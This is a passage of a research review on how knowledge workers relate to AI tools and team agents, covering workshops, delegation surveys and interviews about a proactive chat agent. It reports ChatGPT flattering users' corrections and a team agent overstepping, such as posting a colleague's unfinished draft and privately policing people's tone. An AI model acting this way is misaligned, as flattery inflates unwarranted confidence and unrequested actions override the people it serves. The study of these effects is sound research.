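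The chat logs often didn't match the descriptions. The participant with the car wrote "Excellent work!" to Claude. The one with the bike asked Perplexity, "What if I took a constructivist approach?", which is a question for a colleague with views on theory, and later marked its summaries down like a teacher. Gulay and colleagues grouped the ways in which people behaved into five types:

| Type | What the person does | Example from the workshops |
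|---|---|---|
| Director | Gives instructions | "summarize this article to 3-5 sentences" |
| Trainer | Corrects and steers the system | "The previous summary was better. Rewrite." |
| Partner | Develops ideas together with it | Opens with "Hello Gemini!" and asks for suggestions |
| Student | Asks it for guidance or approval | "analyse if my answer is same as you would get" |
| Consumer | Accepts the answer with little involvement | "please do a summary" |

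Seven people were mainly directors and seven mainly trainers, so most tried to stay in charge. But the team went through the conversations turn by turn, marking each change of role, and found that few people stayed in one role for long. Someone could give orders, then work jointly with the AI, then defer to it within minutes.

The team calls the mismatch relational dissonance. It is the difference between how a person describes what AI is, in general and to them, and how the person and the system interact as the conversation goes on. The survey, the pictures and the discussion provide evidence of the first, and the chat log shows the second. Relational dissonance is not the same as cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, because the person may feel no discomfort and notice nothing. Gulay and colleagues don't regard it as a mistake, since they don't think there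 is one correct way to relate to an AI system.

### One participant's case

Participant P3.2 worked with ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o at the time. Gulay and colleagues read P3.2's survey answers as those of a director, who expects to give the orders. This fits the opening message, in which P3.2 told ChatGPT that it was "an excellent qualitative researcher" and could draw insights from interviews.

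P3.2 then objected to something in the output, and ChatGPT responded, "You're absolutely right to challenge that." After a second correction it replied, "Excellent observation!" Later P3.2 wrote, "I like this idea", and ChatGPT answered, "I am glad to hear that!" The exchange had begun as a set of instructions but now looked like two colleagues encouraging each other, and the team counted P3.2 among the partners. In the survey P3.2 had been a director, and this mismatch between survey and chat is an example of relational dissonance.

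Each step in this derivation needs some interpretation. The survey questions cover, for instance, whether AI would speed up the respondent's research, whether it would be easy to use, and whether the respondent would feel uneasy if AI systems really had emotions. None covers whether AI is a tool or a partner, so the director in the survey is an inference. The partner in the chat is also an inference, because P3.2 may simply have been polite to a tool. Correcting a summary is an ordinary way of directing a program that takes instructions in words, and "I like this idea" also tells ChatGPT which suggestion to continue with. Most of the warmth came from ChatGPT, which is unsurprising because its training favoured answers that people liked.

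Whichever reading is right, the replies can affect how much people rely on the model. Its praise for a correction doesn't show that the correction is right, but a person who takes the praise as a colleague's agreement may become more confident in the result. The team did not grade the summaries, so the workshops can't show whether anyone accepted a bad one because of such praise.

The concept also risks fitting every conversation. The participant who compared AI to a calculator gave it firm, detailed orders, much as one would expect. Gulay and colleagues see dissonance here too, because a more predictable tool would not need such firm boundaries. If both praise and strict orders count as dissonance, it is hard to imagine a chat that would count against the idea. They also conclude that purely instrumental use is "untenable" in knowledge work. Yet they describe directors who kept working to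 stay in control, some of whom avoided conversation with the AI altogether.

Gulay and colleagues acknowledge that the study's set-up could have created the tensions they observed. They recruited people with a poster advertising "Human-AI Relational Dynamics" and gave them a task sheet with the instruction to work "in partnership with your AI". Participants also knew that others would read their chats. The data were incomplete too, since two people did not fill in the survey and three answered only part of it. The team could not retrieve one person's chat log, but still classed that person as a trainer.

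The workshops do support the more modest claim that a person can describe AI as a car and congratulate it on its work in the same two hours. An interviewer who hears only the description has therefore not learned how that person behaves. It would take a larger and longer study to find out how many people do this, and whether they still do it after months with the same system. Gulay and colleagues suggest that systems could make such shifts visible to users, a proposal discussed in a later section.

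### The dispute over "tool" and "teammate"

Researchers disagree about these words too. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the debate, describes why the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman and others prefer "tool". They argue that calling software a teammate belittles human contributions such as creativity and responsibility. They also think it encourages designers to imitate human abilities instead of using what computers do differently. Shneiderman himself says most researchers do not share this view. The review objects that supporters of the "tool" view often merge quite different ideas, and it reports criticism of the examples they use to illustrate and test it.

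By contrast, Boulus‑Rødje and colleagues argue that theories of how people adopt tools don't suit a product that changes with frequent updates, works better as its user gains skill in prompting, and can arouse trust and attachment. Retkowsky and colleagues likewise want their field to think of AI as a teammate or colleague. In *“Collaborating” with AI*, Anthony, Bechky and Fayard (2023) discuss technology as a tool and as a medium, then propose also seeing it as a counterpart within a larger system of work.

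The word "teammate" has no settled meaning. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 53 experiments on human-AI teams. In nearly half of that literature, one person gave an assistant one task after another and always made the first move. Other researchers reserve the term for cases where people and the system depend on each other and the system actively supports the team's shared goals. By that standard, the chatbots in the academics' notes and in the workshops were not teammates, even when people wrote to them warmly. Qadri and colleagues also interviewed people who had an agent in their team chat and found that they didn't agree on the term's meaning either.

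Ten researchers tried to untangle the dispute in *Beyond the Dichotomy of Tool vs. Teammate*, which they presented in November 2026 at BritCHI, a conference on human-computer interaction in London. The paper contains no new experiments. According to RC Trust's *Tool or Team-Mate?*, a summary from the research centre where two of the ten work, it separates three questions:

- What does the system do, and how independently? (the functional perspective)
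- How do people perceive it and behave towards it? (the experiential perspective)
- What role should it have, and who remains accountable? (the normative perspective)

The academics' use of ChatGPT shows why this helps. ChatGPT summarised, translated and rewrote text on request, which is fairly tool-like. The academics experienced it as a secretary or an imperfect partner, but they gave it no part in grading and held themselves responsible for the rest. These answers don't contradict each other, so someone could call ChatGPT a tool because of its function and a partner because of how people experience it. Much of the dispute seems to be of this kind, since Shneiderman's concern about responsibility is normative, while Boulus‑Rødje and colleagues argue largely from experience.

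The answers can still influence each other. RC Trust points out that a system which communicates naturally and makes suggestions unasked may lead people to treat it as a social partner, whatever role their organisation has given it. The title of Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues' *Working With AI* also links team cohesion to how people *perceive* the AI. In that study, 217 people imagined working with an AI that the researchers presented as either a teammate or a tool. In Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?*, the psychologist Alexandra Harris-Watson warns that calling an AI a teammate may make employees feel that their organisation is devaluing them. A later section covers experiments on what happens when a company calls an AI an employee.

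Since these studies, the answer to whether AI is a tool or a partner has changed most in terms of function. Agents now do more of what a colleague would do than ChatGPT did in 2023, but a person is still accountable for the work and may have to answer for steps they never saw.

Shneiderman's point about imitation is harder to place under the three questions because it concerns the people who build these systems. The academics' notes and the workshops can't test it, since both were about users. Testing it would require comparing what designers build when they think of AI as a tool with what they build when they think of it as a teammate.

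## Surveys: what workers say they delegate, check and expect

The self-observation study and the workshops together involved 26 academics and researchers. Surveys have asked much larger groups similar questions about which tasks they would hand over, how closely they check the results, and what they expect from an AI compared with a colleague. The surveys rely on self-reports, and many of their findings are correlations with more than one possible explanation.

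### What people would hand over

Wheeler and colleagues ran their survey between April and July 2026. For each scenario, respondents imagined an AI system that could do the whole task, then answered "how much of the task would you want it to do?" on a scale from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4). People chose "none" in 16% of the 2,601 ratings and "the entire amount" in 15%.

Travel (an average of 2.40) and communication (2.37) scored highest, and mental health and emotional support scored lowest (1.51). Workplace tasks averaged 1.96. The five workplace scenarios were expense claims, job applications, hiring, security monitoring and messages about matters such as pay. Coding counted as learning and drafting emails as communication, so the workplace average doesn't show that people are reluctant to delegate office work in general.

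Trust in the agent had the strongest link with delegation. After adjustment for task type and the respondent's background, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 more points on the delegation scale. People also wanted to delegate more if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less if they worried that automation would make life less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference after adjustment for the other factors.

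These links don't show that raising trust would make people delegate more. Respondents rated their trust after saying how much they would delegate, so someone who had just chosen "a lot" may have given a higher trust rating to be consistent. People who had used AI for a task may also have been keener to delegate it before they first used AI.

Respondents who wanted at least some AI involvement also described how the AI should do the task. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66% included a request for help or collaboration, 48% included a request for the AI to carry out the task itself, and 26% included both. One person wanted an AI to adjust their health routine "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and the person keeps the final say. Only 8.8% of the answers included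 an explicit request for approval, choice or a veto, but the question didn't mention these, so more people may have wanted them.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed developers about agents they already used. The researchers recruited them in August and September 2026, mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate and careless ones. Half of the respondents used agents every day.

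The developers rated how independently their agents worked in 11 activities, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For testing, 53% chose 4 or 5, compared with 34% for planning. But differences between activities accounted for only 2% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between developers accounted for 28%. The other 70% includes measurement error and each developer's preferences for particular activities.

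This seems to conflict with Wheeler's finding that delegation depends on the task, but the 11 activities all belong to software development, while Wheeler's scenarios ranged from packing lists to emotional distress. Agent software may also contribute to the difference, since many agents apply the same permissions to every activity in a session.

Developers' most common reason for working without an agent was that doing the task themselves would be faster or easier (59%). About half said they worked without one when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

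### Careful with code, less careful with actions

A developer can check both the code an agent writes and the actions it takes along the way, such as running a command or opening a file. These actions can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Agents therefore often use a permission prompt to ask the user to approve a single action before taking it.

The survey covered seven types of action. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully checked all or most of their agents' code, 61% often let at least one of these types through without close review, compared with 67% of the other 97 developers.

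The 61% includes anyone who answered "often" or "very often" for at least one of the seven types. Across all respondents, the share for a single type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar, harmless action.

Careful code reviewers were only slightly less likely than the other group to approve actions without close review, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But with about 100 people in each group, the survey could have missed a real difference of moderate size.

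Developers who read diffs, which list the lines an agent has changed, were more careful with four of the seven types of action. Diffs may help people check by giving them something concrete to inspect, or careful people may be more likely to read diffs.

Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but they did not measure how many permission prompts each person received. Someone who sees hundreds a week may encounter more problems and also read each prompt less closely. Some developers may also rely on stopping the agent if something goes wrong, since 57% said they watched its output and intervened when needed. These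 figures are all developers' own estimates, and a later section covers recorded approval rates.

The researchers also asked what would make developers grant more autonomy, and sorted 175 answers into four overlapping groups:

- **Reliable (66%):** the agent gets the work right and checks it.
- **Observable (35%):** it shows what it is doing and why.
- **Bounded (34%):** it works within permissions and other limits.
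- **Reversible (19%):** the developer can undo or contain its mistakes.

In 59% of the answers, developers asked for at least one of the last three. One developer would give an agent broad freedom if it were hard for the agent "to create a large, silent failure". It is less clear that developers would use the extra information. One asked for a log of the agent's actions that people could review, but only 20% of the respondents said they currently logged or audited agent actions.

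### Confidence in AI and critical thinking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) studied how confidence relates to checking in a wider range of jobs. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 knowledge workers and collected 936 examples of work tasks they had done with AI. For each task, respondents reported whether they had thought critically, for example by setting a clear goal, refining a prompt or comparing the answer with another source. They also rated whether AI had changed the effort needed for activities such as breaking down a problem.

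People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more. Respondents also said they spent less effort gathering information and producing text, and more on verifying answers and fitting them into their work.

Confidence in AI may make people careless, but people may also be confident because the AI is good at that particular task, in which case checking less can be sensible. Rarely checking could also keep confidence high, because someone who seldom checks answers finds few mistakes. Microsoft Research later summarised the survey as suggesting that people may review output less critically when they see a task as low-stakes.

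Later research only partly supports the result. In *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) surveyed 891 college students in the United States and Türkiye. Neither the students' confidence in working with AI nor their opinion of their own thinking ability directly predicted critical thinking. Both were linked to practical experience with AI, which was linked to critical thinking only through two habits: dividing and coordinating work with the AI, and actively reworking its output.

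This study surveyed students and used a single yes-or-no question to measure whether they had thought critically, so it doesn't replicate the 2025 survey. But it does suggest that what people do with an answer matters more than how confident they feel. In *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review of research on AI and human skills, Fan and colleagues (2026) also class the 2025 survey as self-reported and cross-sectional, meaning it collected answers at one point in time. The survey is still useful as a description of what workers reported about the tools they had then, but it can't show that confidence in AI reduces critical thinking.

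### What people want from a colleague and from an AI

In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 22 Microsoft employees about the best colleagues and AI tools they had worked with. They used the interviews to list 75 qualities, such as honesty, patience and knowledge of the field. In July and August 2026, they then invited 20,000 employees to take a survey and received 1,534 usable responses, or about 8%.

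One group of 732 people rated how important the qualities were in a human colleague, and a separate group of 802 rated the same qualities in an AI. Each person rated about half the list. The scale ran from "detrimental" to "essential", so people could rate a quality as harmful rather than just unimportant.

The researchers found no substantial difference between the groups for 38 of the 75 qualities. Employees wanted skilled, dependable and honest work from both people and AI. Of the other 37 qualities, 18 mattered more in people and 19 in AI.

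Ownership, accountability, sharing credit and managing conflict ranked relatively higher for people than for AI. In 59% of the AI group's explanations of its ratings for such qualities, respondents said that accountability had to stay with humans. Employees particularly wanted AI to have expert knowledge, be constantly available, show its sources and signal uncertainty clearly. They also wanted it to disagree with them when necessary, and one respondent did not want "a lap dog or yes man".

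The AI group was divided over 17 qualities, which a sizeable minority rated as unimportant or detrimental. Ten of these concerned warmth and recognition, including empathy and friendliness. Some people liked an AI that made them feel safe from judgement, while others found artificial care insincere or worried that it would replace care from people. Six more concerned influence over how people work together, such as settling conflicts, building consensus and acting without being asked. One respondent had to do "damage control" after an AI acted too early.

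These lists may partly reflect the faults of current AI. People may ask an AI for sources and honest disagreement because they have seen it invent facts and flatter them, whereas they can ask a colleague to explain. If AI improved, the list for AI might look more like the list for colleagues. The lists also come from two separate groups, which may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

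The survey also bears on the dispute over "tool" and "teammate". The more AI had felt like a co-worker to respondents, the more importance they placed on its warmth and sense of ownership. The differences were small, at most 0.13 points on the five-point importance scale for each step on the co-worker question. Working with an AI that seems like a colleague might create these expectations, but people who want warmth from software may also be quicker to see it as a colleague.

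### The etiquette of sharing AI-made work

Choudhuri and colleagues also asked what counts as good or bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches the respondent. They grouped 991 written answers by theme, and one answer could fit several:

| What people expect of the sender | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Read and verify the work before passing it on | 64% |
| Understand it well enough to explain and answer for it | 22% |
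| Avoid leaving the checking or editing to the recipient | 19% |
| Challenge the AI's answer instead of simply accepting it | 17% |
| Say that AI was involved and how much it did | 12% |
| Avoid automating personal messages or using AI to profile colleagues | 6% |

The percentages show what came to mind for respondents, so the 12% for disclosure doesn't mean that everyone else opposed it. About 5% rejected special disclosure or thought the real lapse was failing to use AI. A few objected to senders who only add a label asking the reader to verify the content, because this leaves the reader to finish the checking. One respondent's colleague used AI to summarise a document the respondent had written, then asked the respondent whether the summary was correct.

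People may not follow these rules when they are the sender. One Microsoft employee wrote, "Vet what you share. If you don't understand it, don't share it." Yet half of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. The surveys covered different people, but both describe work in which AI can produce material faster than anyone can read it. Microsoft sells AI tools and encourages their use, so its employees' expectations may differ from those of workers in a hospital or a small company.

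### Asking AI instead of a colleague

Some Microsoft employees said that receiving unchecked AI work had made them trust the sender less. In an October 2026 *Harvard Business Review* article, Kate Niederhoffer and four co-authors describe their survey of more than 1,000 desk workers in 20 industries. *AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026), a blog post about the article, reports that trust and coordination drop by at least 20% when people turn to AI for help instead of a colleague.

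Werdmuller's wording implies that AI causes the drop. In the sentence Werdmuller quotes, the article says only that trust and coordination "seemed to erode" as people turned to AI more. The blog post doesn't explain how the survey measured trust or which groups were compared to get the 20% figure.

AI could plausibly weaken trust, because asking for help is one way colleagues get to know each other and learn what others are doing. But people in weak teams may also turn to AI more. Someone whose colleagues are slow to answer or quick to criticise has a good reason to ask a chatbot. The article mentions fear of judgement and a wish not to impose as reasons for avoiding colleagues, and both existed long before AI. Remote work or staff cuts could also both reduce contact between colleagues and increase the use of AI.

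Other studies fit the idea that the state of the team affects AI use. The programmers Stray and colleagues observed turned to ChatGPT last when they had a partner to ask. Microsoft employees whom AI helped more placed slightly more value on human colleagues who coordinate work, take ownership and care about others. This is some evidence that useful AI doesn't make colleagues seem unnecessary, though it doesn't show that the employees trusted their own colleagues more.

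Both effects could occur together. Low trust could lead people to ask AI, and having fewer conversations could then lower trust further. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to follow teams from before they started using AI, or give AI to some teams at random.

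## An agent placed in working teams: what its users reported

Most of the AI tools in the surveys work only when somebody opens them. A proactive agent also acts without being asked, for example by posting in a team chat. This was one of the qualities that divided the Microsoft employees. In September 2026, Qadri and colleagues published interviews with people whose teams had worked with such an agent, called Team Agent, for up to five months. The paper describes the employer only as a large technology company, but all 16 authors work at Google.

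### The agent and the interviews

Team Agent had its own account, like an employee, and took part in team chats, shared documents and code repositories. People could call on it by tagging it, but it could also post, react with an emoji, edit a document or send someone a private message without being asked. The developers instructed it to be friendly and sociable so that people would treat it as a teammate. Each team had a separate copy with its own memory.

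The developers mainly wanted the agent to take over the background work of coordination:

| Kind of help | Example on request | Example without a request |
|---|---|---|
| Bug tracking | Adds a comment that the team has found the cause of a fault | Files a bug report after a discussion in the chat |
| Scheduling | Sends someone the background documents ten minutes before a meeting | Schedules a meeting that the chat seems to call for |
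| Communication | Summarises what someone missed | Suggests moving a derailed discussion out of the group chat |
| Information | Looks up the steps for releasing a project | Turns a brainstorming discussion into a project document |
| Project monitoring | Writes up what the team learned from fixing a fault | Points out work that departs from an earlier decision |

Every team member signed a consent form before the agent joined. An administrator in each team chose the folders and documents the agent could open, and teams could limit whom it messaged privately. Adding "#NoAgent" to a message or document kept the agent from reading it.

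More than 20 teams used the agent over five months. Together, the teams and the agent wrote over 41,000 turns of conversation, including more than 11,000 by the agent. In June and July 2026, three researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams for about 45 minutes each. They asked each participant to describe a time the agent had helped and a time it had done harm.

The researchers deliberately picked people with both positive and negative attitudes, so the split between enthusiasts and critics can't show how popular the agent was. Eleven of the 17 participants were software engineers at a company where people are used to trying new AI. Eight had used the agent for a month or less, four of them for only a week. Everyone came from a team that had adopted it, so the study doesn't cover teams that turned it down.

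Some of the paper's authors built Team Agent, but the three interviewers did not, and they told participants so. The developers saw only anonymised quotations and final findings, and commented on the paper after the others had written it. The results are unflattering to them, which makes it less likely that they suppressed bad news. But the paper treats the agent as a probe, a device for provoking reactions, rather than a finished product to evaluate. The developers gave it a wide range of behaviours for that purpose, so it probably caused more friction than a more cautious agent would have. They also kept changing it during the five months, so participants may have been describing rather different versions.

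### What it did well

Participants used Team Agent to keep track of projects whose details changed often, to hand off administrative tasks and to find connections between related projects. One manager called it a "lifesaver".

Another participant benefited from Team Agent's ability to search a busy chat. They had posted a design document that got lost among later messages. A month later, a technical lead asked the agent about design documents, it brought up this one, and the lead approved it.

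The agent sometimes helped without being asked. It messaged the same participant when their work had drifted from the team's plan, and it suggested a meeting when an exchange in the group chat went on too long. In a channel with 1,500 members, it nudged two people who were dominating the conversation to move to a side thread. A third participant said the agent had uncovered a fault using an approach that "no human would have possibly tried to execute".

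These are individual successes that people remembered. Qadri and colleagues did not measure time saved or compare teams with and without the agent. They describe the failures in more detail because they were studying friction.

Companies now sell similar agents and give more examples of their benefits. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* describes an agent for the chat program Slack, with one Claude in each channel that everyone there can see and instruct. The product page, *Tag Claude in Slack*, says the agent "doesn't wait to be asked".

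*How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes three cases. A marketing employee turned a slightly tense thread of more than 15 messages into a document for customers in 45 minutes and four drafts. A product lawyer set up a channel where Claude checks marketing material first, which cut legal review from a day or longer to 30 minutes per item. The third employee had Claude search a week of messages for problems customers had reported. It listed 37, and when she asked it to check its work, it found 15 more.

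In each case, someone gave Claude an assignment or standing instructions, and people checked at least part of its work. The first list of customer problems missed more than a quarter of those Claude eventually found, and the marketing employee noticed that an incomplete thread had skewed the draft. Anthropic chose these examples to sell a product, so they can't show how often the agent helps. As in the Team Agent successes, much of the benefit came from searching and condensing more text than a busy person would read.

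### Old notes, false errors and an unfinished poster

Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current. It cited old or speculative notes in discussions as if they were "the law of the land", as one participant put it. It also compared versions of a document and marked the differences as contradictions, even though the team had only changed its plans. The manager who called the agent a lifesaver described a morning when developers arrived to find notifications about many such comments and left their own work to look at errors that did not exist.

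When people were only trying out ideas in the chat, the agent created documents that "no one has ever opened or read". Its developers had built it to turn brainstorming discussions into documents, but these teams did not want the documents. It also tagged a vice president in 16 bug reports, although engineers handle bugs.

Another participant kept a draft poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, the participant said that it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted a link to the draft. This didn't break any access rules, because the whole team could already open the folder, but most colleagues would have understood from the answer that the poster wasn't ready.

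The agent and the team lacked what the delegation framework calls common understanding. The Lund students had a similar problem with ChatGPT, but they decided what to paste into it and what to do with the answer. Team Agent opened the files itself and could act on a misreading in front of everyone.

The developers stopped the agent from revealing private conversations in group chats by keeping those conversations out of its context there. One participant found that this made the agent less useful, and compared it with a program manager, whom people tell things in private so that the manager can act on them without repeating them. Participants whose teams used one agent in several chats worried instead that it would share something from a chat with 20 people in one with 1,500. Another participant pointed out that even engineers sometimes misjudge what they can share, so it would be hard to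 write software that makes this judgment correctly.

*Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) describes a team that handled the problem differently. Its members kept notes, specifications, data definitions and earlier work in a repository called Common Context, which both people and agents used. They also used "question loops", in which an agent asked structured questions one at a time and the team had to state choices it might otherwise have left unsaid. Members often gathered for these sessions and debated the answers, and on one question three people gave three different answers.

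Here the agent's questions exposed a gap in the team's shared understanding. Team Agent could widen such a gap by quoting whichever file it found. The repository also helped members who rarely worked in the same place stay aware of each other's work. This was a single team, so its experience can't show how much of the improvement came from the repository, the questions or the people. But it suggests that some of Team Agent's failures came from how it got its information and are not inevitable when an agent is put in a team.

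### Speaking at the wrong moment

One participant complained that Team Agent would interrupt a lively debate with an offer to arrange a meeting, when people were "doing fine discussing right here in the chat". Another noted that the offer creates a "social obligation", because two colleagues then have to turn down a meeting with each other that neither wanted. The same kind of suggestion had pleased the participant in the overlong exchange, so its value depended on the conversation.

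An experiment on timing suggests why this is hard for an agent. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, had 89 people chat in groups of two to four about research or plans for a trip or event. Afterwards, the participants wrote factual messages that an AI could usefully have added. Each group member then marked the best moment for a message and the range of moments when it would have been acceptable. The researchers showed the chats to 15 language models one turn at a time and had the models decide when to post each message.

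The models posted 46% of their messages before anyone in the group would have wanted them, and only 1% after it was too late for everyone. They matched somebody's ideal moment 19% of the time, compared with 58% when they could see the whole conversation before choosing. In the reasoning they wrote before posting, the models justified the message only by its relevance to the current turn in 93% of cases, and they almost never considered waiting.

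People who had not taken part in the chats did somewhat better at the same live task, but they were also early with 40% of messages. The members of a group agreed on the ideal moment for only 30% of messages, although they usually had some acceptable moment in common. So even an agent with good judgement can't please everyone in a chat. Team Agent's task was harder than the one Wang and colleagues set, because they supplied messages that people had written, while Team Agent also had to work out what was worth contributing.

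An agent's suggestions may be better received if it waits for a natural break in the work. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, gave 15 professional developers an assistant that made 229 unrequested suggestions about their code over five days. The developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that appeared just after a commit, when a programmer saves a finished set of changes, and dismissed 62% of those that appeared just after they had turned down an AI edit.

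Some of that difference may be unrelated to timing, since a developer who has rejected one suggestion has reason to expect little from the next. Two of the four researchers also work for JetBrains, the company whose programming software they tested. Still, software can detect a commit, whereas a chat among colleagues rarely has such a clear stopping point, and an interruption there disturbs several people.

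### Who may tell whom what to do

One team gave Team Agent a name and female pronouns. A member of that team spoke of its "soul" and trusted a sociable agent more than one that sounded like a machine. Others disliked this sociability. One "never imagined it was going to try to be my friend" and said that a human personal assistant would not send emojis to keep up the boss's self-esteem. Even the manager who valued the agent so highly did not want it to act human or give praise, and refused to call it a teammate.

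The agent also commented on how people spoke. When an engineering lead told it in a team channel to "stop talking", it privately thanked the lead for the direct feedback and asked to receive it in private in future. The lead was impressed enough to share a screenshot, and one participant concluded, "It has a feeling." The developers' instruction to behave like a friendly teammate seems enough to explain the message. In another team, the agent took a sarcastic joke seriously and privately objected to the joke's language and mood, which "freaked" out a participant.

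A colleague's praise and criticism carry weight because of that colleague's position, but the agent had not been given a position. A participant compared it to an intern with nine people "telling them what they should be doing". The delegation framework was built for one person and one system, and it has no rule for whose instruction counts when two colleagues want different things.

People disagreed even more about whether the agent should direct them. Some did not want software to "babysit" them, and one said that feedback on a person's behaviour was "a manager thing". But another wanted the agent to challenge people as a good technical program manager would. The manager could imagine such a challenge being useful when a manager behaves badly in the chat and no one dares to object.

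Some of this came from participants' concern for their own jobs. One participant said that employees are "paid to make those decisions" and should keep making them. The manager wanted people to keep some responsibilities so that they could improve and advance in their careers. Participants had less patience with the agent's own learning. One observed that people take time to explain things to a junior colleague who needs help, but expect an agent to be useful from the start.

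*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared two agent personalities more systematically in a classroom experiment. In weekly chat sessions of about ten minutes, 48 students in 17 teams solved problems with an agent that decided when to join in. The researchers randomly gave nine teams a version that questioned quick agreement and the other eight a supportive version that encouraged quiet members and acknowledged overlooked contributions.

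Students rated the supportive agent less helpful in every session the researchers analysed, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Yet the students who worked with it used words such as "teammate" more often than the other students did. Treating an agent as a teammate and finding it useful are apparently separate judgements, as they were for some of the Google employees. But the supportive agent was not allowed to propose solutions, so its low ratings can't be attributed to its warmth alone.

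Teams with the supportive agent began with a lower opinion of their own collaboration than the other teams and ended with a higher one. The agent's encouragement may have worked gradually. The students may also have bonded over finding the agent irritating, which would fit the finding that the teams that rated it least helpful improved the most. An interview after the first week would have missed this change, which is a reason to be cautious about the reports from the four Google participants who had used Team Agent for a week.

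### Consent and earned autonomy

A participant who felt that the agent had been "thrust upon us" judged everything it did more harshly. "It's the person who speaks the most who is least invited," the participant said. Another complained about the agent's private messages and could not remember anyone on the team agreeing to them. Both had the protection of the consent form and the team's settings, but these did not make everyone feel they had agreed. An administrator could decide who received messages, and people may sign a form because the rest of the team wants to try something.

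Participants who saw the agent as their own team's experiment were more forgiving of it. One, whose team had long explored using AI in writing complicated reports, compared it to a puppy that is fun and full of potential but that nobody trusts yet. Qadri and colleagues conclude that feeling in control makes people more willing to use and trust an agent. That is plausible, though teams that chose to experiment were probably already keener on AI.

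Several participants thought an agent should earn its autonomy as a new employee does. One said that a junior colleague starts with easy tasks and gets harder ones after doing those well. Team Agent could do nearly everything from the first day. The participant who felt it had been forced on the team said, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space", and would start with an agent that acts only on request, then let it take the initiative later. One team did something similar by giving the agent low-stakes tasks in the team's own chat, where members could correct its mistakes before anyone else saw them.

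But success at easy tasks is a weaker guide with an agent than with a person. An engineer who is excellent at finding faults has usually spent years among engineers, and can be expected to know that a vice president doesn't handle bug reports. The agent did some things very well and others very badly, a combination that one participant said is unusual in humans. Its skill at debugging was therefore not a good reason to trust it to write freely in shared documents.

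An agent would therefore have to earn autonomy separately for each kind of task. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) recommends this, based on the company's experience with agents in its own chats. People first review an agent's work by hand, record which types of task it handles reliably, and give it more freedom on those types. Anthropic's engineers eventually let agents fix 500 bugs independently. The article also recommends testing tasks again when the model changes, a step that has no equivalent with a junior colleague. The article promotes Anthropic's products and reports no failures comparable to Team Agent's, but Team Agent's critics also wanted an agent to prove reliable before it was given more autonomy.

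An agent that performs badly at first may never gain users' trust, because they may stop paying attention to it. One Google participant learned early on "not to trust it" and began to ignore it. In the classroom study, by contrast, ratings of the agent's helpfulness changed from session to session. They rose when the agent contributed more, and students' trust in AI before the course did not predict them. The students had to work with the agent every week, so they kept getting new evidence about it, much more than an employee who ignores an agent would get.

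Participants also found it hard to tell whether the agent had retained a correction. One could ask it to respond less often, and it would answer "Sure", but they had "no idea where that updated in her memory". The developers interviewed for MemoSync had the same problem with coding agents. The uncertainty is greater in a team, because eight other people may also be giving the agent instructions. Another participant wanted to know in detail how the agent worked so they could learn the best way to communicate with it, and had to work this out alone.

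### Requests that nobody answers

One participant said Team Agent made it harder to get help from colleagues in the team chat. When someone posted a problem, the agent would react in the thread, and colleagues would see the reaction and assume that somebody was dealing with it. "It's the agent and they're not helping me at all," the participant said. The participant called this a "bystander effect", psychologists' term for people's tendency to help less when others who could help are present.

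Another participant said that in their team, an emoji under a message can mean that a colleague has read it or taken care of it. Team Agent also reacted with emojis, and people had to guess what they meant. The agent's thumbs-up may not carry the small commitment that a colleague's does.

The study's evidence for this effect is one person's account. Researchers could test it with Google's records of the conversations, for example by comparing how often colleagues answered a request when the agent had already responded and when it hadn't. They would have to allow for requests the agent had actually solved, since colleagues had no need to answer those. Qadri and colleagues suggest using such records in future research, but their own findings rest on the interviews.

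*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) reports a related effect, that using language models for work tasks reduces people's intention to ask colleagues for help. It cites earlier research by Zhai and Qu in which people who asked an AI felt more autonomous and less indebted than people who asked a colleague, and so turned to AI more afterwards. Intentions are weaker evidence than a record of who asked whom. But if people stop asking in a team where others have stopped answering, each group may take the other's silence for a lack of interest.

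### Leaving the shared chat

Several participants felt watched, and one said the agent was "like big brother". The agent's private messages about tone made this worse. One participant who had heard about them felt they had to be "super positive all the time". Another had worked to make the team's chat a place for candid conversation and felt that the agent undermined this.

One user described taking sensitive conversations about hiring to a chat without the agent, and another set up private chats to keep some independence. A third suspected that their team had been using its chat less since the agent was added, but Qadri and colleagues did not check this against the message counts.

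The paper notes that the agent gathered and stored data much as the employees' existing email and chat systems did. Unlike those systems, it took part in the conversation as a colleague. People can forget that a company stores their messages, but not when an agent responds to a joke by commenting on their mood. The "#NoAgent" label offered some protection, but the writer had to remember to add it each time.

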